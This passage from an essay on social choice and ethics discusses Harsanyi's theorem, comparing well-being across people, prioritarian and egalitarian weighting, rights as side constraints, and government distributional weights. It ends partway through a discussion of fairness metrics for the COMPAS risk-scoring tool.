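Total well-being is 1 whether Ann or Bob gets the kidney, so a society that maximises the sum must be indifferent between tossing a coin and giving the kidney to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a "fair shake", and concluded that social preferences need not obey expected utility theory. He rejects the independence axiom, which implies that if giving the kidney to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Bob, any lottery between the two options is exactly as good as either.

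Mongin and Pivato show that dropping independence isn't enough to justify preferring the coin toss. However the coin lands, one patient gets the kidney and the other doesn't, which is as good as giving it to Ann without a toss. Anyone who prefers the toss must therefore reject the principle that two options are equally good if their results are equally good in every case. That principle is hard to reject, though rejecting it may be right if fairness depends on how the result came about.

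Harsanyi replied that society should meet the same standards of rationality as individuals. Sen answered that this assumes what is in dispute, namely what those standards are. The economist Mark Machina described a mother with one present and two children who would rather toss a coin than choose which child gets it, a preference that is hard to call irrational.

Harsanyi also argued that Ann and Bob have already been through a "great lottery of life", in which each had an equal chance of being the other, so a further lottery adds nothing. This will persuade only people who already accept the impartial observer argument, because Bob never had that chance in any sense that could matter to him now.

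A better defence is to describe the outcomes more fully. If it is bad for Bob to be passed over without a chance, his utility when the doctor simply picks Ann might be −0.1 instead of 0. Giving her the kidney then has a total of 0.9, so the toss is better. This defence is consistent with the theorem, but it works only if the unfairness makes Bob's life worse. Someone who thinks the toss is fairer even if it makes no difference to Bob's well-being needs something besides the sum, such as a constraint that equal claimants have equal chances.

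Concern for equality can also conflict with the Pareto premise. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, a coin toss determines which of two people gets 81 and which gets 9, so each expects 45. Under another policy, the toss determines who gets 64 and who gets 25, so each expects 44.5. Both people prefer the first policy, so by the stronger Pareto principle society must prefer it too. But the second policy leaves a much smaller gap between them however the coin lands, and anyone who thinks the smaller gap justifies an expected loss of half a point each must reject the principle.

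### Comparing one person with another

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. We gave Ann's cure a utility of 1, but we could have given it 10 and divided her weight by ten without changing any decision. So equal weights have no meaning until we know how Ann's scale compares with Bob's.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Together with the theorem, this gives a plain sum in which everyone's utility is on the same scale. But to apply the principle, we must already be able to tell when Ann and Bob are equally well off.

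One way to compare people's well-being is to set everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. This requires no insight into anyone's feelings, but someone whose worst outcome is a late train then counts as much as someone whose worst outcome is death. A hedonist could instead count the smallest differences in pleasure that each person can notice, which would favour people who notice finer differences. Harsanyi asked whether an observer, using imagination, would rather be in Ann's position with her tastes or in Bob's with his. But empathy has limits, and Mongin and Pivato point out that Alice may be able to take on some of Cleopatra's characteristics but presumably not all of them. QALYs avoid the problem through the convention that a year in full health counts as 1 for everyone.

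The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that comparisons of different people's happiness could not be scientific. According to Econlib's *The Poverty of Social Choice*, his reasons were that happiness has no natural unit and that people may differ in how keenly they feel things. Economists had often defended progressive taxes by arguing that a dollar is worth less to the rich than to the poor. Robbins showed that this argument relied on an ethical judgement, according to the Mises Institute's *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*.

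His critique left economists free to recommend Pareto improvements, but most public decisions make someone worse off. Planners who refuse to compare one person's well-being with another's cannot weigh gains against losses when choosing between the town and the valley for their clinic. They could still ask each resident to rank the sites, but Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings alone meets a short list of conditions that seem reasonable.

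Complete scepticism about comparing people's well-being is hard to maintain. Greaves calls it a platitude that $100 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and few people would deny that a broken leg is worse for Bob than a stubbed toe is for Ann. Harsanyi argued that anyone who meets his conditions must act as if they could compare people's utilities, even without enough facts to do so objectively. But they could act on almost any comparison, since a planner who gave Bob a hundredth of Ann's weight would satisfy all three premises. Robbins seems right that choosing the weights takes an ethical judgement, but some choices are much easier to defend than others.

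### When people disagree about the facts

So far Ann and Bob have agreed on the probabilities. When people disagree about them, they may all support the same plan for incompatible reasons. Suppose a new railway will pass Ann's shop if the rock under a hill is hard, and Bob's if it is soft. Ann is 60 per cent sure that the rock is hard, and Bob is 60 per cent sure that it is soft. The invented figures show how much each would gain or lose on a common scale.

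| | Hard rock | Soft rock |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | +20 | −25 |
| Bob | −25 | +20 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

Each expects to gain 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 25 = 2, so both want the railway, even though it will certainly do more harm than good overall. The economist Philippe Mongin called such agreement "spurious unanimity". An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war when both are confident.

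Mongin proved in 1995 that the problem is general, using Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, in which people can assign different probabilities to the same event. Suppose that Ann's preferences, Bob's and society's all satisfy Savage's axioms, that society follows any unanimous preference, and that Ann and Bob rank at least one pair of options the same way. Then if Ann's and Bob's utilities differ, their probabilities must be identical. Real people usually differ in both, in which case the premises cannot all hold and Harsanyi's theorem becomes an impossibility result. According to Mongin and Pivato, the conflict remains even if Savage's central axiom is replaced with a much weaker one.

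One response is to respect people's values but not their beliefs about the facts. The planner would use Ann's and Bob's utilities with the best available probabilities, and reject the railway. This seems right here, because neither of them has any special authority on rock, but it means overruling everyone affected. It can also be hard to separate outcomes from gambles, because a "cure" may still carry some risk of relapse.

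Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed a compromise, under which society must follow unanimous preferences only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. Social value is then a weighted sum of people's utilities for outcomes, and society's probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. But this can also go wrong, as an example adapted from Mongin and Pivato shows. Two rescuers think there is a 49 per cent chance that a missing walker is in the west valley, a 49 per cent chance that he is in the east valley and a 2 per cent chance that he is on the ridge. One searches the east valley and the other the west, and neither finds him. Before they talk, each thinks there is a 96 per cent chance that he is in the valley the other searched. They therefore agree on the probability that he is in one of the valleys, and both would rather send a team to the two valleys than to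 the ridge. Together, however, their evidence proves that he is on the ridge. People should therefore share what they know before anyone counts their preferences.

### Choosing a sum as the objective

A planner who accepts Harsanyi's premises must use some weighted sum of utilities, which excludes many other objectives. For example, someone who would rank every policy by the position of the worst-off person has to reject at least one premise, and should be able to say which.

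The premises alone do not justify maximising total QALYs. A health service that does so must also hold that five QALYs for certain are as good for a patient as an even chance of ten or none. If patients may reasonably prefer the certain five, the service should instead add up a measure that rises by less with each extra QALY a patient gains. The service must also defend giving a QALY the same weight whoever receives it, use probabilities that reflect the evidence, and decide whether equal patients are entitled to equal chances.

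The theorem applies to a fixed population, so it cannot determine the value of a policy that changes how many people are born. It also covers only which options are better or worse, not whether a promise or some other duty rules out the best one.

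## How much the distribution should count

If a planner simply adds up well-being, one extra point counts the same whether it goes to someone with 20 points or someone with 2. Many people think the point matters more to the person with 2, and some also object to the gap between the two people. A planner who shares either concern needs a different social welfare function, which is a rule that ranks outcomes by everyone's levels of well-being.

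Suppose a government must choose among three policies that affect three groups of equal size. Everyone agrees on what would happen:

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 16 | 2 | 38 |
| B | 13 | 12 | 9 | 34 |
| C | 11 | 11 | 10 | 32 |

### One formula, many rules

Economists often use a family of functions that differ only in a number g, which measures aversion to inequality:

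W = Σ w^(1−g) / (1−g)

Here w is a person's well-being, and Σ means the sum over everyone. When g is 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the sum of the logarithms of w replaces it. The economist Anthony Atkinson made functions of this kind standard in 1970, for incomes rather than well-being.

When g is 0, W is the ordinary sum. When g is 0.5, W is twice the sum of the square roots, and the doubling doesn't change the ranking. As g increases, the lowest levels matter more, and the rule approaches maximin, which ranks options only by how well off the worst-off are.

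| Rule | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (g = 0) | 38 | 34 | 32 | A |
| Sum of square roots (g = 0.5) | 9.89 | 10.07 | 9.80 | B |
| Sum of logarithms (g = 1) | 6.46 | 7.25 | 7.10 | B |
| Lowest level (maximin) | 2 | 9 | 10 | C |

Policy A is best when g is below about 0.4, policy B when g is between about 0.4 and 5.1, and policy C when g is higher. People can therefore disagree about which policy is best while agreeing on all the facts.

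We can see what a value of g implies by adapting a test that the economist Arthur Okun proposed in 1975. In our version, we carry well-being in a leaky bucket from one person to another who has half as much. A small gain to the second person counts 2^g times as much as the same gain to the first, so if g is 1, the transfer is worth making as long as less than half leaks away. Someone who uses this formula to justify preferring B to A need only accept a leak of about a quarter, but to justify preferring C to B they must accept a leak of 97 per cent. This is so high because moving from B to C takes three points from the first two groups and gives only one to the third, which was not far behind.

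A planner who uses square roots must also decide what kind of life counts as zero, because adding the same amount to every level can change the ranking. If we add 10 to every level in the first table, the sum still favours A and maximin still favours C, but the sum of square roots now favours A instead of B. The formula gives no real value for lives below zero.

### Priority or equality

Any rule in this family with g above 0 is prioritarian, because a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is. In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, Derek Parfit distinguished this view from egalitarianism, the view that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. A prioritarian cares how badly off people are, whether or not anyone else is doing better. Parfit compared badly off people to people high on a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived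 lower down.

Suppose Group 3 under policy A were the only people in the world. A prioritarian would value giving them another point exactly as much as before, but an egalitarian would have one fewer reason to help them, since there would be no gap to close.

The two views can still recommend the same policy. A simple egalitarian rule might take the total and subtract half the gap between the highest and lowest groups. A then scores 29, B 32 and C 31.5, so B is best, as it was with square roots.

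Parfit's main objection to egalitarianism concerns levelling down. Suppose a disaster reduced everyone under policy A to 2 points. Two groups would lose a great deal and nobody would gain, but an egalitarian must say that the disaster made things better in one way, because it removed the inequality. Parfit pointed out that, by the same reasoning, it would be in one way better if everyone who could see went blind, because they would then be equal with the blind. Prioritarians don't have to say this, because W falls whenever someone loses and nobody gains. But maximin, the limiting case, ranks the disaster equal to policy A, since the lowest level is 2 either way. Leximin, a refinement of maximin, avoids this by comparing the next-worst-off group when the worst-off are tied.

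Egalitarians can reply that "better in one way" does not mean "better overall". By the simple rule above, policy A scores 29 and the disaster scores 6. The reply fails if equality counts for too much. If the rule subtracted twice the gap, A would score 2 and the disaster would rank higher.

The philosopher Larry Temkin gives a bolder reply, that an outcome can be better in some way even if it is better for nobody. He argues that if the wicked had better afterlives than the saintly, something would be wrong even if correcting it benefited nobody. People who think wrongdoers can deserve punishment that helps no one already accept a similar idea. Other egalitarians object to inequality only when reducing it would help someone, which avoids Parfit's objection but makes it less clear why equality matters in itself. The objection is therefore good evidence against giving equality great weight,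 but it does not refute egalitarianism.

Prioritarianism has its own problem, which Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raised in 2009. Suppose a doctor is treating a patient whose treatment affects nobody else. One treatment gives the patient an even chance of 16 or 4 points of well-being, and the other gives her 9.5 for certain. The gamble has the higher expected well-being, 10, so she should want it if well-being is all that matters to her. But a prioritarian doctor who compares average square roots would choose the safe treatment, which scores 3.08 against the gamble's 3. That choice is hard to justify, because no worse-off person could complain about the gamble.

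Prioritarians could instead take the square root of each person's expected well-being. This rule allows the gamble, but it also favours tossing a coin to decide which of two patients gets 16 and which gets 4, rather than giving both 9.5. It therefore gives up some concern for whoever ends up worst off.

### What Rawls proposed

Economists often call maximin "Rawlsian" when they apply it to utility, but John Rawls measured advantage by primary goods, such as income, wealth and opportunities, which people need whatever their plans. His difference principle, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), requires social and economic inequalities to be of the greatest benefit to the least advantaged members of society. He rejected utility as the measure partly because he held people responsible for their own aims. In his view, someone who is miserable without fine wine is not entitled to more income than someone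 who is happy with water.

Rawls's difference principle applies to a society's basic structure, which includes its constitution, property law and economic system. He did not offer it as a rule for choosing which patient to treat or where to put one clinic. He defined the least advantaged as a social group, judged by its prospects over a whole life, rather than as whoever is worst off on a given day. The principle ranks below equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, so a government could not take the vote away from some citizens to raise the incomes of the poorest, even if that would maximise the lowest level of well-being.

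These differences matter because objections to maximin do not always apply to Rawls. If policy B gave the groups 1,000, 1,000 and 9, maximin would still favour C, giving up almost 2,000 points in total to raise the lowest score by one. John Harsanyi argued in 1975 that maximin is also absurd as a rule for individuals. A New Yorker offered a much better job in Chicago would have to refuse it if it meant catching a plane, because the plane might crash.

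Rawls agreed that maximin is not a sensible rule for most risks, but he defended it for one choice, in which people select society's basic structure without knowing their own place in it or having any basis for estimating their chances. He also thought that just institutions would not in practice produce choices as lopsided as the one between 1,000 and 9. That is partly a prediction about how economies work, so a planner who uses maximin as the objective for a single project cannot rely on it.

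### Whether small losses can outweigh a large one

Every rule in the family except maximin lets enough small losses outweigh a large one. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon described a case that makes this hard to accept. Heavy equipment in the transmitter room of a television station has crushed Jones's hand and is giving him painful electric shocks. Freeing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes, and the match will last another hour. Scanlon believes the station should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching.

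Suppose that leaving Jones there lowers his well-being from 11 to 1, and that interrupting the broadcast would lower each viewer's from 11 to 10.999. By the ordinary sum, the station should leave him if it has more than 10,000 viewers. With square roots this threshold rises to about 15,400, and with g = 2 to about 110,000. A higher g raises the threshold but never removes it. Maximin supports rescuing Jones however large the audience is, but only because it counts no one's well-being except his. It would also favour giving him a slightly softer pillow over saving a million people's legs, provided that those people would still be better off than he is after losing them.

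The most radical response is to deny that numbers matter. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek imagined having a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five who each need a fifth. He would toss a coin to give everyone an even chance. He argued that nobody would suffer the loss of five lives, since each of the five would lose only their own.

Frances Kamm and Scanlon object that Taurek's coin toss gives some people no weight. If one stranger needs the drug and another needs it just as much, the two claims balance. If a third person joins the second and we still toss a coin, the third person's life has made no difference to what we do. Taurek could reply that the third person has a 50 per cent chance of rescue, like everyone else. But the objection remains strong, because the same coin toss would have been right if that person had not existed. The argument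 supports saving the larger number when the losses are equal, without implying that many small losses can together outweigh the loss of a life.

In 2014, Voorhoeve defended a compromise in which a claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it. We add up only the relevant claims. The viewers' claims are irrelevant because missing part of a match is trivial compared with Jones's injuries. Losing a hand may be serious enough to count against losing a life, so saving a great many hands could outweigh saving one life.

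The trouble comes when we compare several options. Suppose a hospital can do only one of the following:

- save one person's life
- save 1,000 people from losing a hand
- save 100,000 people from losing a finger

Suppose that losing a hand is relevant to losing a life, and losing a finger is relevant to losing a hand, but losing a finger is not relevant to losing a life. Suppose also that the smaller claims, when relevant, are numerous enough to outweigh the larger ones. Then saving the hands is better than saving the life, saving the fingers is better than saving the hands, and saving the life is better than saving the fingers. No objective function can reproduce this cycle, because an objective function gives each option a fixed score.

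If all three options are open, the view implies that the hospital should save the hands, because the threat to a life makes the fingers irrelevant. If the dying patient then dies, the fingers become relevant again and the hospital must switch to saving the fingers, even though it was never going to save that patient. Voorhoeve accepts this and argues that the available options can properly affect which claims count. That makes the view coherent, but a planner would have to filter out the irrelevant claims again for each set of options before adding up the rest.

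Alastair Norcross argued in 1997 that we already let small benefits outweigh lives. A lower speed limit would prevent some deaths, yet few people think it is wrong to allow faster driving for the convenience of millions. One reply is that each driver gets the convenience in return for a tiny risk, whereas Jones is already suffering and gets nothing from the match. This seems right, but it considerably narrows the case for limiting how small benefits add up. A station that wrote its safety rules before the season began might reasonably accept a very small risk to each engineer. Such limits are more convincing when someone already faces a severe loss than when a planner spreads small risks across a population.

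### Weights in government appraisal

In cost-benefit analysis, governments apply distributional weights to money. The usual formula is:

weight = (median income / recipient's income)^e

If e is 0, every pound counts equally. In the United Kingdom, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the official guide to appraising public spending, sets e at 1.3, so an extra pound to someone on half the median income counts about 2.46 times as much as a pound to someone on the median. Analysts use the median income of each group, adjusted for household size, and must show the weighted results next to the unweighted ones. Under the guide, they should estimate effects on people's welfare when redistribution is an aim of the proposal or its distributional effects are highly significant.

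In the earlier example, 100 rich commuters would each pay £500 for a shorter drive, and 200 poor villagers could each pay £100 for their only clinic. Suppose the commuters earn twice the median income and the villagers earn half of it.

| e | Value of the drive | Value of the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £50,000 | £20,000 |
| 1 | £25,000 | £40,000 |
| 1.25 | £21,000 | £47,600 |
| 1.3 | £20,300 | £49,200 |
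| 1.5 | £17,700 | £56,600 |

The clinic is worth more whenever e is above about 0.66. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) gives plausible estimates of e from 1.0 to 1.5, so the clinic is worth more across that whole range.

The Treasury presents 1.3 as an estimate of how quickly extra income loses its value to people as they get richer. So although e resembles g, a utilitarian could use these weights without any special concern for the worse off. A prioritarian would add a further weight for low well-being itself.

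The Treasury uses 1.3 to weight gains to people alive today, but 1.0 for a closely related quantity when it compares present costs with future benefits. A pound to someone twice as rich therefore counts 0.41 times as much if that person is alive today, but half as much if they live in the future. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, describe the 1.3 as a measure of aversion to inequality and recommend 1.25 for both purposes. Someone on half of another person's income would then get about 2.4 times the weight. The Treasury published its response on 28 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026), so analysts should check which figure now applies.

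Many economists would rather choose projects without weights and help the poor through taxes and benefits. With e at 1.3, £1 to a villager counts as much as £6 to a commuter, so the weights could justify a project that cost commuters almost £6 for every £1 that villagers gained. A cash transfer would probably waste much less. This is a good reason to compare such a project with a transfer, but not to ignore distribution when no transfer will happen.

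Weights can also be misapplied. Where an agency already values every life at the same sum, weighting that sum by income would count a poor person's life 2.46 times as much as that of someone on the median income. Analysts must also know who benefits in the end. If a new bus route leads landlords to raise rents, some of the gain passes from poor passengers to property owners. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) examines how benefits pass into other markets.

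In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations, in November 2023. The new version allowed agencies to weight costs and benefits by income. It suggested an exponent of 1.4 for the weights, which would count a dollar to someone on half the median income about 2.64 times as much as a dollar to someone on the median income. On 31 January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the office to revoke it and restore the 2003 version, under which agencies should describe distributional effects separately. That April the office's director withdrew the 2023 version of a companion circular on federal programmes and reinstated the one from 1992 (Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

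The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, argued that the 2023 update could have made regulations much more beneficial to households on low and moderate incomes. CPAC, a conservative advocacy organisation, called the weights subjective. The weights do involve judgement, since estimates of e vary, but an unweighted analysis sets e at 0, which is further from those estimates than any of the official figures. Defenders of unweighted analysis can say that it measures only efficiency, but then it cannot by itself show that a regulation does more good than harm.

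Few analysts had used weights before these changes. *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?* (2026) examined 907 cost-benefit analyses produced in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union between 2016 and 2020. Only five, all British, used distributional weights, mainly for policies that moved income between rich and poor. Only three of the 907 calculated the net benefit to any particular group. Freeman and Groom found in 2026 that British departments still used weights inconsistently, and recommended that departments use them routinely.

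## Rights and fairness as limits on what may be optimised

A distributional weight changes how much a gain counts, but enough gains to other people can still outweigh any one person's loss. Many people think some ways of treating a person are wrong even when they raise the weighted total. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described rights as side constraints, which limit how anyone may pursue a goal and are not part of the goal.

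### Killing one to prevent five killings

A planner could instead try to protect rights by including them in the objective, so that every violation lowers the score. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) recounts that Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights" and thought it missed what matters about rights. Suppose five people are each about to murder a different victim, and you can stop them only by killing an innocent sixth person. If your aim is to minimise murders, you should kill that person, because one murder is fewer than five, but if the right not to be killed is a side constraint, you must not kill them even to prevent the other murders.

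Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, found an air of paradox in such views. If murder is bad enough to be forbidden, it seems odd to forbid the act that would result in the fewest murders. His objection goes beyond the constraint's effect on total well-being, because the act it forbids would reduce violations of that same constraint.

One reply is that each of us has a special responsibility for our own acts, so the duty not to murder does not include a duty to keep the number of murders down. Steuwer (2023), in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, defends a version based on the agent's relation to the people the agent would harm. But if you have planted a bomb that will kill five people, and can stop it only by killing a sixth, all the killings would be yours. *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* (2019) argues that the idea of responsibility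 for one's own acts gives no guidance by itself in such a case.

The philosopher Frances Kamm offers a second reply, based on the victim's moral status. She argues that if nobody may kill you even to prevent more killings, you have a higher status than you would otherwise have. The five potential victims share that status, even though it does not save them. Critics answer that a rule requiring people to rescue the five would also express respect for them, so it is unclear which rule gives people the higher status.

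Defenders can also deny that respecting something means producing as much of it as possible. A loyal friend does not betray you to make five other people more loyal to their friends. This seems to me the best answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it does not show that the constraint is correct.

*The Cost of Constraints* (2021) gives a reason to doubt constraints, based on what you should hope for as well as what you should do. Suppose you could prevent five murders by killing a sixth person. If you should not do so, you should presumably prefer the outcome with five murders to the one in which you kill and save the five. Now suppose you kill the sixth person but fail to save the others. That is much worse than killing and succeeding, because five more people die. The outcome with five murders must therefore be better than the failed attempt by an even larger margin, though the two differ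 by only one killing. A defender of constraints must either accept that this one killing matters more than the other five deaths or allow you to hope for an outcome that you may not bring about. The second option avoids that conclusion, but onlookers might then reasonably hope that you break the rule.

Nozick argued that people have separate lives, so there is no larger social being whose gain could make up for one person's loss. *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* (2005) finds no sustained justification for side constraints in his book and argues that if people need not sacrifice themselves for the best overall result, others should not be able to force them to. This argument explains why rights should have some force, but not how much. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) accuses Nozick of sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely"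 on this question. One can consistently think it wrong to kill one person to save five but permissible to kill one to save a million.

### What a constraint does in a calculation

When an objective pulls against a constraint, the best permitted option usually meets the constraint only barely, as with the developer who built the minimum number of rent-stabilised flats. Putting figures on the transport example from Laufer and colleagues shows how much this can matter. Suppose a city has 100 hours of bus service a day to allocate. Each hour on busy routes makes £50, and each hour in poor neighbourhoods loses £20. The city could hire a firm that maximises profit but must provide at least 30 hours in poor neighbourhoods, or run an agency that maximises those hours but must not lose money. With these invented figures, and whole hours only, the results are:

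| Arrangement | Hours in poor neighbourhoods | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Firm maximises profit, with minimum access | 30 | £2,900 |
| Agency maximises access, within its budget | 71 | £30 |

In each arrangement, whatever remains after meeting the limit goes to the objective. The city could get the same service from the firm by raising the minimum to 71 hours, but it would first have to find out that 71 hours was affordable, and the firm has no reason to tell it.

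The shadow price of a constraint is the rate at which the best achievable result improves as the constraint is relaxed. If the city lowered the minimum from 30 hours to 29, the firm would avoid a £20 loss and make another £50, so the shadow price is £70 an hour. The agency would have to pay a subsidy of the same amount to get one more hour in poor neighbourhoods. If the firm would have run 40 hours there anyway, the shadow price of the 30-hour minimum would be zero.

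An analyst can calculate shadow prices for rights too. Suppose a hospital may test a drug only on people who consent, but could finish its trial 30 days sooner by enrolling ten unconscious patients without consent. The shadow price of the consent rule is then about three days of delay per patient. That figure does not measure what the right is worth, and a drug company that offered more would not be entitled to buy an exemption. If enough volunteers came forward, the shadow price would fall to zero, but patients would still have a right to refuse.

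One way to test whether a limit can be traded against other goals is to ask whether it should change when meeting it requires giving up more. If the city would reduce the minimum bus service when the shadow price rose to £200, it is trading access for money, and £70 is useful evidence of the rate. If the hospital would require consent whether doing so took three days or three years, it has no such rate. The shadow price may still be useful there, for example by showing that it would be worth paying more staff to find volunteers.

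### Whether every duty can become a value

A planner who could write every duty into the objective would not need separate constraints. Philosophers call this rewriting "consequentialising". For example, *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes how one could restate an absolute ban on lying by having each person assign infinite disvalue to their own lies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consequentialising is appealing because it might keep what is attractive about consequentialism without utilitarianism's implausible conclusions.

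Brown shows that this cannot work for every moral theory if consequentialism means maximising a single good. On his definition, one complete ranking of outcomes must determine every choice, so that an option is right exactly when nothing available ranks higher. He proves that a theory fits this definition only if it meets three conditions:

- **Agent neutrality:** which options are right does not depend on who is choosing.
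- **No moral dilemmas:** at least one available option is always right.
- **Dominance:** if x is right and y is wrong when both are available, y is never right when x is available.

Nozick's constraints fail the first condition. Suppose that in one outcome only you violate a right, and in another only I do. You must choose the outcome in which I violate a right, and I must choose the one in which you do, so no shared ranking of the outcomes fits both duties. Absolute duties that can conflict fail the second condition, because when they do conflict, every option is wrong.

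Brown illustrates the third condition with a rule that permits any option with at least 80 per cent of the greatest available well-being. If the options offer 120, 100 and 80, the rule permits 100 but not 80. If we replace the 120 with 60, it permits both 100 and 80. Voorhoeve's view of competing claims fails the condition in the same way. It implies that the hospital should save hands rather than fingers when someone's life is also at stake, but fingers rather than hands when no life is at stake.

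Someone who wants to consequentialise constraints can reply that the good differs from person to person, so each person should minimise their own violations. Brown objects that these duties never compare an outcome for you with an outcome for me, so many different rankings fit them equally well and none is *the* good. The objection is decisive only if consequentialism requires one shared good. It may not matter to a health service, which needs to rank only its own options. But if the service may not violate one patient's right even to avoid committing five such violations later, its ranking must also change over time, to give priority to the violations it would commit now.

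Even a successful rewriting may lose the reason for a duty. A nurse might keep a patient's secret because she promised the patient, or because she wants as few broken promises as possible on her own record. She would act the same either way, but the second reason seems to be about the wrong person. Brown sets such explanations aside and asks only whether two theories permit the same acts.

When every option breaks a rule, an optimiser with strict constraints reports that there is no solution. One with finite penalties still returns the least bad option, and the planner may not notice that it breaks a rule.

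### Absolute duties under risk

Assigning infinite disvalue to an outcome causes problems when the facts are uncertain, because any chance of that outcome, however small, has an infinitely bad expected value. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that almost anything you do might break a promise you have forgotten, so an absolute ban on risking this would forbid almost everything. A ban that applied only when you were certain of breaking a promise would almost never apply.

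The natural compromise is to forbid an act when the chance that it breaks the rule exceeds some threshold. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a problem for this. Two skiers are about to set off separate avalanches, each of which will kill ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier responsible. You may kill a deliberate attacker but not someone who is causing the danger by accident. Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent, and each skier has an independent 8 per cent chance of being innocent. You may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is:

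1 − 0.92² = 15.4 per cent

So you may not shoot both, even though shooting one makes no difference to whether you may shoot the other when you consider each separately.

One response is to apply the threshold to each potential victim. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, argue that constraints protect individual people, not collections of them. On this view you may shoot both skiers, because neither faces more than an 8 per cent chance of being wrongly killed. The view fits the idea that people have separate lives, but Huemer thinks it permits much worse acts. Suppose a soldier could end a war either by shooting a man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being innocent, or by destroying one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. Each inhabitant faces only a 10 per cent risk, so a limit of 10 per cent would forbid shooting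 the man but could permit destroying a city. A planner would need to limit the expected number of victims as well as the risk to each.

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney instead applies the threshold to each choice. You make a separate choice about each skier, even if you could carry out both choices with one bullet. But if you could only shoot both or neither, you would have a single choice with a 15.4 per cent chance of killing an innocent person, so you would have to let all twenty people die. Tarsney admits it is very counterintuitive that this depends on whether you could have shot the skiers separately.

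He also answers the complaint that any threshold is arbitrary. Suppose you have tickets to a match but may have promised to help a friend paint her house at the same time. To an absolutist, keeping a promise is better than any ordinary pleasure and breaking one is worse than any ordinary loss. If you made no promise, the match is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. Once the chance that you promised reaches 50 per cent, painting is at least as likely as the match to reach any level of value, and more likely to reach the highest, so you should paint. Below 50 per cent the argument does not settle the choice, so it gives only partial guidance on whether to shoot people who may be innocent.

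A criminal court that convicts 1,000 people, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being innocent, will almost certainly punish someone innocent. Huemer concludes that an absolute ban on knowingly punishing the innocent may rule out any workable system of criminal justice. He recommends giving the duty not to punish the innocent a large but finite weight, and multiplying that weight by the probability of breaking the duty.

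*A Paradox for Weak Deontology* (2009) describes a problem with giving rights finite weight, so that a large enough benefit can override them. In its example, two prisoners are being tortured with electric current. One dial adds a unit of pain for the first prisoner and removes two from the second, and another dial does the reverse. If it is wrong to harm one person for a somewhat larger benefit to another, it is wrong to turn either dial. But turning both leaves each prisoner with one unit less pain, which they would both want. Anyone setting a constraint must therefore decide whether it applies to single acts or to whole policies. For criminal justice, the policy seems the better unit, because people can then compare each person's risk of wrongful punishment with the protection that person receives.

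### Fair predictions and different groups

Some courts in the United States use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial. People often ask that these scores be equally accurate across racial groups. A designer can make this a constraint on the algorithm, but "equally accurate" has several meanings.

Suppose an algorithm flags some defendants as high risk. Four quantities describe its results in each group:

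- The base rate, p, is the share of the group who go on to reoffend.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- The false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of people who reoffend whom the algorithm did not flag.
- The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom it flagged.

Correctly flagged people make up p(1 − FNR) of the group, and wrongly flagged people make up (1 − p)FPR. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongly flagged people for each correctly flagged one. So:

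(1 − p)FPR = p(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, they must have different false-positive rates, unless the algorithm never flags anyone wrongly or never flags a reoffender. Here are two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
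|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get one in the first group.

This was the centre of a dispute about COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool made by the company Northpointe. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica treated medium and high scores as flags and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years.

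| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| False-negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |

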